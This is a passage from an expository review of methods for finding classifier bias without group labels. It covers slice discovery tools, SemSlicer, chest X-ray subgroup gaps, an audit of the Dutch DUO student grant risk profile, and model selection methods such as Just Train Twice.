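The researchers then tested the hypotheses on new photographs. They used CLIP to find candidates that matched each description, confirmed up to 40 by eye, and measured how often the model recognised the object. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. The researchers could not find the required 15 matching photographs for 44 hypotheses, which left 136.

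| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Both tools beat a random selection of errors, but only Domino's advantage was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's 14-point lead over the random selection has a margin of error of about 20 points, even if the hypotheses are treated as independent. The three ranked in the same order when the researchers changed the 20-point limit or the way they sampled photographs.

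Participants also found the tools' slices easier to describe, but this didn't make their hypotheses more accurate. For Domino and PlaneSpot, the correlation between how many photographs fitted a hypothesis and whether the hypothesis was correct was only 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. Earlier evaluations had often treated a coherent slice as a success without checking whether the description was true.

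People also often disagreed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the tools' slices, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. The photographs showed easily recognizable objects, and bias in text is probably harder to spot. Johnson and colleagues suggest, however, that people who know the subject, such as content moderators, might do better than students.

### Why a slice can misrepresent a group

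Slice discovery selects examples partly because the classifier got them wrong, so the error rate in a slice is a poor estimate of the rate for the whole group it seems to represent. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments, whoever they mention. Among 200 harmless comments about Muslims, it flags 20. A slice discovery method might return 16 of these 20, together with four that the filter did not flag. A reader would see that 80% of the comments in this slice were wrongly flagged and conclude that the filter is biased, even though its error rate is the same for harmless comments about Muslims as for all others.

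In Yu and colleagues' test on Civil Comments, MCSD found a slice of toxic comments of which a classifier caught only 25.2%, compared with 61.2% of all toxic comments. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from the whole toxic set and asked for the main difference. Its output described the slice as containing critical discussions of conservatism and defences of marginalised groups. After reading the comments, Yu and colleagues concluded that the classifier tends to miss toxicity in comments that are very positive about minorities. This is plausible, but the 25.2% applies only to comments that MCSD chose for their high error rate. Testing the idea would require collecting all the toxic comments that defend minorities, including those the classifier caught.

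SemSlicer does this kind of collecting. Yang, Hong and colleagues designed it in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) to check suspicions that come from slice discovery or elsewhere. The user enters a description, such as "Muslim", and the program turns it into a yes-or-no question, which a language model answers for every text in the dataset. A stronger model can supply a few worked examples first, and a person can improve the question. The selection doesn't use the classifier's errors, so the resulting slice is not biased towards them.

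One test of SemSlicer used 26 groups that already had labels, including identity groups in HateCheck and in a sample of 6,000 comments from Civil Comments. According to those labels, existing classifiers were significantly less accurate on seven of the groups. SemSlicer's slices also showed significantly lower accuracy on all seven, and on one other group where the labels did not. Collecting one slice from the 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for crowd workers.

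The size of the gaps was less reliable. These are some of the results for Civil Comments from the most accurate fully automatic version:

| Comments that mention | Agreement with raters (F1) | Accuracy on raters' group | Accuracy on SemSlicer's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 69.1% | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| White people | 78.7% | 81.4% | 78.1% |
| Gay people | 40.9% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| Muslims | 73.1% | 87.3% | 88.5% |
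| Jewish people | 69.1% | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| Anyone or no one (all comments) | | 93.5% | 93.5% |

The classifier's accuracy on comments about gay people was 10.7 points below average when the comments were grouped by the raters' annotations, but only 5.7 points below when they were grouped by SemSlicer. Its accuracy on comments about Jewish people was slightly below average by the annotations and above average by SemSlicer. The annotations also contain some mistakes. Yang and colleagues read 40 comments that SemSlicer had wrongly included according to the annotations, and thought that 24 of them did belong, such as some that mention "Pride" or "scripture". The groups are also small, with only about 50 comments in the sample that mention Black people and 30 that mention gay people.

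Even if a slice contains exactly the comments that mention a group, accuracy on it depends on how many of them are toxic. Suppose a filter misses 40% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, regardless of whom they mention. Given the proportions of toxic comments in Civil Comments, it would be right on 92% of all comments but only 85% of those about gay people. Comparing false positive and false negative rates separately avoids this problem.

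People can also help find the members of a subgroup by labeling examples. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for slices of Jigsaw's toxicity data by repeatedly requesting labels for the comments the detector was least certain about. A few hundred labels were enough to detect comments about women or Christians with high accuracy, but high accuracy is easy to reach if most comments are outside the slice. Detectors for some slices based on readers' reactions, such as comments they disagreed with, did not improve much with fewer than 1,000 labels. Like SemSlicer, this method needs someone to suspect a problem with a group first.

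### Gaps between patients in chest X-rays

A classifier can do well overall but badly on a subgroup of patients that nobody has defined, a problem that *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* calls hidden stratification. Medical images are useful for testing methods that look for these subgroups because hospitals often record a patient's sex and age, so researchers can check whether the subgroups a method finds correspond to known performance gaps.

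In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) investigated a gap in how well chest X-ray classifiers perform on men and women. Earlier studies had found that the classifiers did better on men for some diseases and on women for others, even when the training data had equal numbers of men and women. A previous test had not supported one proposed explanation, that breast tissue obscures the image.

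Olesen and colleagues trained classifiers to detect a collapsed lung and clustered the X-rays by the classifiers' internal representations. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer (1 for disease, 0 for none). The best and worst clusters differed in how many patients had a chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung. The classifiers consistently gave a higher probability of a collapsed lung when the X-ray showed a drain, whether or not the lung was collapsed.

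In one of the two datasets, 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. The classifier's AUC differed significantly between men and women on ordinary test data, but not after the researchers equalised the share of drains. This suggests that drains cause much of the gap, although the clusters also differed in other illnesses.

For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses air, the researchers used the clusters to identify heart-monitor cables as a possible source of error. Among patients without the disease, 95% of the X-rays checked in the worst cluster showed cables, compared with 10% in the best. Finding this required labeling only 100 images from each cluster. The researchers suggest that the cables may explain the gap between the sexes for this disease too, but they did not test this by balancing the data.

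Yu and colleagues' algorithm also found differences in how hospitals had taken the images. On one of the same datasets, a sample from its slice of ill patients contained only frontal X-rays, and a sample from its slice of healthy patients contained only side views. These are weaknesses, but neither result shows whether they affect some patients more than others.

Olesen and colleagues tried to explain a gap between the sexes that they already knew about because the datasets recorded each patient's sex. Without those records, the same clusters could still have led them to the drains, but they would not have known that, among patients without a collapsed lung, men were more likely than women to have a drain.

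## When an unsupervised finding can replace a labelled test set

Better clustering cannot make up for missing demographic labels, because the same decisions can be fair or unfair to a group depending on who belongs to it.

### Why the data alone cannot settle it

Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit, half of them from group A and half from group B, and a fraud filter wrongly flags 100 of them. Here are three of the possibilities:

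| Wrongly flagged in A | Wrongly flagged in B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 50 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 20% |

If the evaluator has no group labels and no features related to the group, the data look identical in all three cases. Checking a million people would only confirm that the filter flags 10% of them. Statisticians call a quantity like this gap unidentifiable. But a few labels can be enough to show that a gap exists. Suppose the evaluator asks 20 of the 100 flagged people, chosen at random, for their group, and all 20 belong to A. If the error rates were equal, the chance of this would be less than one in a million.

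A proxy such as neighbourhood may not be enough to determine the gap between groups. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an evaluator with one dataset that links proxies to decisions and another, such as a census, that links proxies to groups. They prove that the gap is unidentifiable unless the proxies perfectly predict either people's groups or the decisions (and also the correct answers, if the gap is in error rates). The evaluator can also identify the gap by assuming, as the weighted estimator does, that group membership is unrelated to these outcomes among people with the same proxies, but they warn that this assumption is often wrong.

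Without that assumption, the data give only a range. If a share a of the people in a neighbourhood belong to group A and the filter flags a share d, then

max(0, a + d − 1) ≤ share who are in A and flagged ≤ min(a, d)

Suppose the 1,000 people live in two neighbourhoods of 500. Group A makes up 90% of the first, where the filter wrongly flags 80 people, and 10% of the second, where it wrongly flags 20. Between 30 and 100 of the flagged people then belong to A, so the false positive rate for A could be from 8 percentage points lower to 20 points higher than for B. If A instead made up 98% of the first neighbourhood and 2% of the second, its rate would be 8 to 16 points higher, which would establish that the filter treats A worse. In the case studies by Kallus and colleagues, the ranges were wide for mortgage lending, with location and income as proxies for race, and narrow for doses of the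 drug warfarin, with genetic data as proxies.

Unsupervised methods use only the first dataset. They can reveal that a filter flags many people in one neighbourhood, but the evaluator needs another source to find out who lives there.

### The Dutch student grant profile

A Dutch case makes it possible to check an unsupervised finding against official figures. Students in the Netherlands receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to look for students who claimed the larger grant without really having moved out. It computed

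risk score = education factor × (score for age and distance from parents + adjustment)

The education factor ran from 0.8 for university to 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education. An 18-year-old at those lowest levels who lived 500 metres from their parents scored 1.2 × 100 = 120. A 20-year-old university student who lived 60 kilometres away scored 0.8 × 20 = 16. Neither score includes the adjustment, which applied only to some students aged 21 or over. DUO rated a score of 60 or more as high risk, and its staff then chose by hand whom to investigate.

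Although migration background was not an input, the government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European background and later announced €61 million in compensation. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* reports that in October 2024 a court annulled one of DUO's decisions because a discriminatory profile had selected the student.

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025; conference version July 2026), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues tested whether an unsupervised method would have pointed to the problem. Several of them work for Algorithm Audit, the Dutch foundation that offers the method as a free tool.

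### Hierarchical bias-aware clustering

The method comes from a 2021 paper on recommendation systems by Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya. It needs a bias metric, a number for each person, which in this audit is 1 if the profile rated the student high risk and 0 if not. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet chosen, choose the one where the metric has the highest standard deviation. For a metric of zeros and ones, this is the cluster whose high-risk share is closest to 50%.
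3. Split it into two clusters of students with similar features.
4. Keep the split if both halves reach a minimum size and the higher of their two averages is at least as high as the average before the split.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when no clusters are left to choose or after a set number of rounds.

The condition on averages in step 4 has no effect, because a cluster's average always lies between those of its halves, so the higher one can't be below it. Only the minimum size can prevent a split. The metric only determines which cluster to split. The split itself depends on the students' education, age and distance from their parents. The audit used k-modes, which represents each cluster by the most common value of each feature and assigns each student to the cluster they differ from least.

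Comparing high-risk ratings between clusters tests demographic parity. Holstege and colleagues could not compare error rates for the whole population, because they knew whether the grant was justified for only 3,179 students whom DUO had reviewed. They excluded 34,050 students whose risk was unknown, usually because DUO did not know how far the students lived from their parents. That left 214,599 students in the 2014 data.

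Clusters formed using a bias metric can differ on that metric by chance. Holstege and colleagues therefore used sample splitting. They formed the clusters on 80% of the students, assigned the other 20% to the nearest cluster, and compared the ratings only among that 20%. In simulations with no real bias, clusters still differed substantially on the data used to form them, but not on new data.

They also used the Bonferroni correction, as Gardner and colleagues did for words, to limit false alarms from testing several clusters. It divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of three clusters has to pass at 1.7% instead of 5%, which makes real differences harder to detect.

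### What the clusters had in common

The algorithm returned three clusters:

| Cluster | Share of students | Typical students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | At university, far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 57.4% | In higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 16.3% | In vocational education, close to their parents | 50% | 41% |

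All three clusters differed significantly from the remaining students, but this result is less informative than it looks. The algorithm formed the clusters from the same three features that the profile used to rate students, so large differences in ratings were almost inevitable. DUO's scoring table already showed that vocational students who lived near their parents got high scores. Large samples can also make small differences statistically significant. In the 20% of the data held back for testing, the high-risk share in cluster 2 was only 2 percentage points lower than among the other students, yet the difference was highly significant.

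The last column of the table uses data from the national statistics office, which had counted how many students with each combination of education, age and distance were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. Holstege and colleagues averaged these official shares over the combinations in each cluster. From the clustering alone, a reader would have seen a cluster of vocational students and had to guess whether migration background was involved.

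The clusters also depend on the settings. An appendix to Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports an earlier run with a minimum cluster size of 25,000, in which the cluster with the most high-risk ratings contained only students at the upper levels of vocational education. The education factor was higher for the lower levels, where 63.3% of students had a non-European background. An investigator who followed up only that cluster would have missed these students.

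### From clusters to a gap

The table can be turned into an estimate of the gap if, within each cluster, the profile was equally likely to rate students high risk whatever their background. The rate for students with a non-European background would then be

(0.263 × 0.10 × 0.03 + 0.574 × 0.17 × 0.19 + 0.163 × 0.41 × 0.50) / (0.263 × 0.10 + 0.574 × 0.17 + 0.163 × 0.41) = 0.0527 / 0.1907 = 28%

The same calculation gives 18% for everyone else, a gap of 10 points.

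According to official counts reported by Algorithm Audit, 36.0% of the 42,800 students rated high risk had a non-European background, compared with about 15.3% of the 171,810 rated lower risk. The profile therefore rated about 37% of students with a non-European background high risk and 16% of the others. The true gap was 21 points, more than twice what the clusters implied. Like the weighted estimator, the cluster calculation misses the part of the gap that arises between students in the same cluster. It also understates the gap for 2019, when the two clusters found imply about 6 points and the official counts give about 14.

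The estimate is almost useless without the assumption of equal treatment within clusters. The inequality above shows that the three clusters are compatible with any gap from −25 to 87 points, so we can't even tell which group the profile treated worse.

The official statistics could have given a much better answer without clustering, which merged 160 combinations of education, age and distance into three groups and lost most of the information in them. Apart from the adjustment for some older students, the combination alone determines the rating. Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap is identifiable when the proxies predict the decision, as they do here. Adding up the official counts for the high-risk combinations would therefore have given almost the exact gap, without revealing any student's background to DUO.

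Even with complete labels, the evaluator must choose whom to compare. Algorithm Audit's headline result, that students with a non-European background were twice as likely as those of Dutch origin to be rated high risk, includes students whose risk was unknown. With them included, the 2014 rates are 28% for students with a non-European background and 14% for everyone else. The match with the 28% implied by the clusters is a coincidence. In 2019, including the students with unknown risk reverses the result. Among students with a known risk, the profile rated about 48% of those with a non-European background high risk and 34% of the others. When students with unknown risk are included, those with a non-European background were rated high risk at 0.9 times the rate of students of Dutch origin. Many of the students with unknown risk were migrants whose parents' address was not on record.

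The largest disparity arose after the profile had rated students' risk, when DUO's staff chose whom to check. In 2014, they selected students with a non-European background 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and 5.5 times as often even among students rated high risk. Clusters based on education, age and distance could not reveal this disparity, because students with the same three features end up in the same cluster whatever their background.

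### Choosing a model without group labels

Developers usually train many versions of a classifier and keep the one that does best on validation data, which are examples set aside for this purpose. Some training methods try to protect groups on which the classifier does poorly without using group labels, but developers may still need those labels to choose the methods' settings.

The method in *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a first model briefly, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first got wrong appear many times. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, accuracy on the weakest group, blond men, was 81.1% when the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation data. It fell to 40.6% when they chose them by average accuracy, which needs no group labels. On the bird photographs of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7%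 to 62.5%. Both lower figures are worse than those of an ordinary classifier whose settings the researchers chose with group labels.

Another way of choosing loses much less. *Change is Hard* (2023) compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets. It also measures how much worst-group accuracy developers lose on six of these datasets when they select models without group labels, compared with always picking the best version for the worst group. One rule selects the version with the highest overall accuracy. Another looks at accuracy within each class, such as toxic and harmless comments, and selects the version whose weaker class does best. Here are the losses in percentage points:

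| Dataset | Chosen by weaker class | Chosen by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| Civil Comments | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average of all six | 1.8 | 15.0 |

Choosing by the weaker class probably works well here because the weakest group often belongs to the rarer class. Only 15% of the people in CelebA's training data are blond, so a version that does badly on blond people overall will tend to do badly on blond men too. The rule does little to protect a small group in a large class. If 20 out of 1,000 harmless comments mention Sikhs and a filter wrongly flags all 20, its accuracy on harmless comments falls by only 2 points. The losses also varied a lot, even on the same dataset. On CelebA, their standard deviation was 6.3 points, more than the average loss.

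### Four uses of an unsupervised finding

Whether an evaluator needs group labels depends on how the finding will be used: to flag possible bias, choose between models, estimate a gap between groups or certify that there is no gap.

The evidence best supports using an unsupervised finding to raise a suspicion of bias. Cluster 3 contained many of the students whom the profile affected most. In *Just Train Twice*, the first model's errors included 96.9% of the training examples from the worst group in Civil Comments. But that group made up only 7.8% of the errors, so someone reading them would mostly see other comments. A finding can also fit more than one group, as cluster 3 does. Amnesty International argues that DUO's profile discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race, because it gave vocational students higher scores, and the cluster is consistent with both.

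Holstege and colleagues already knew which group the profile had harmed, so the Dutch audit was not a blind test. Amnesty International reports that employees and lawyers had raised concerns about discrimination, which DUO did not investigate sufficiently. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that nearly every student who took DUO to court had a migration background. An unsupervised tool is more useful where nobody has complained yet, but only if someone follows up on the result.

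For choosing between models, the evidence is mixed. Without group labels, accuracy in each class is a better guide than overall accuracy, but a small labelled set may be worth collecting. *Just Train Twice* did as well on CelebA with 993 labelled validation photographs as with nearly 20,000, and 119 were enough on Waterbirds. If blond men were as rare among the 993 as in the training data, there were only about nine. Nine photographs may help to reject a bad model, but they are too few to measure the chosen model's accuracy on blond men, since the margin of error would be about 26 points at an accuracy near 80%.

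Estimating a gap between groups requires some information about the groups. In the Dutch case, this came from official statistics, and the estimate was less than half the true gap because the clusters were too coarse. A modest survey would have done better. With rates of 37% and 16%, and about a fifth of students in the smaller group, a random sample of about 240 students who reported their background would have had an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A sample of about 2,100 would have measured it to within 5 percentage points. Comparing error rates would also require knowing which students had misused the grant, based on checks that did not depend on the profile. Algorithm Audit judged DUO's random samples too small to show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that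 a Dutch state commission has since advised the government to replace data-driven profiling with random checks or to check everyone. Enough random checks would also make it possible to compare error rates.

Unsupervised findings have the least support when they are used to certify that there is no gap between groups. Suppose a clustering method divides the 1,000 people entitled to a benefit into ten clusters, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of each. The evaluator sees no difference between clusters, yet if half of every cluster belongs to group A, all 100 flagged people could still come from that group. Finding no suspicious cluster is reassuring only if proxies almost determine people's groups, or if the decision depends on a few known inputs and official statistics give the group shares for every combination of them. In both cases the reassurance comes from the information about groups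 rather than from the clustering.
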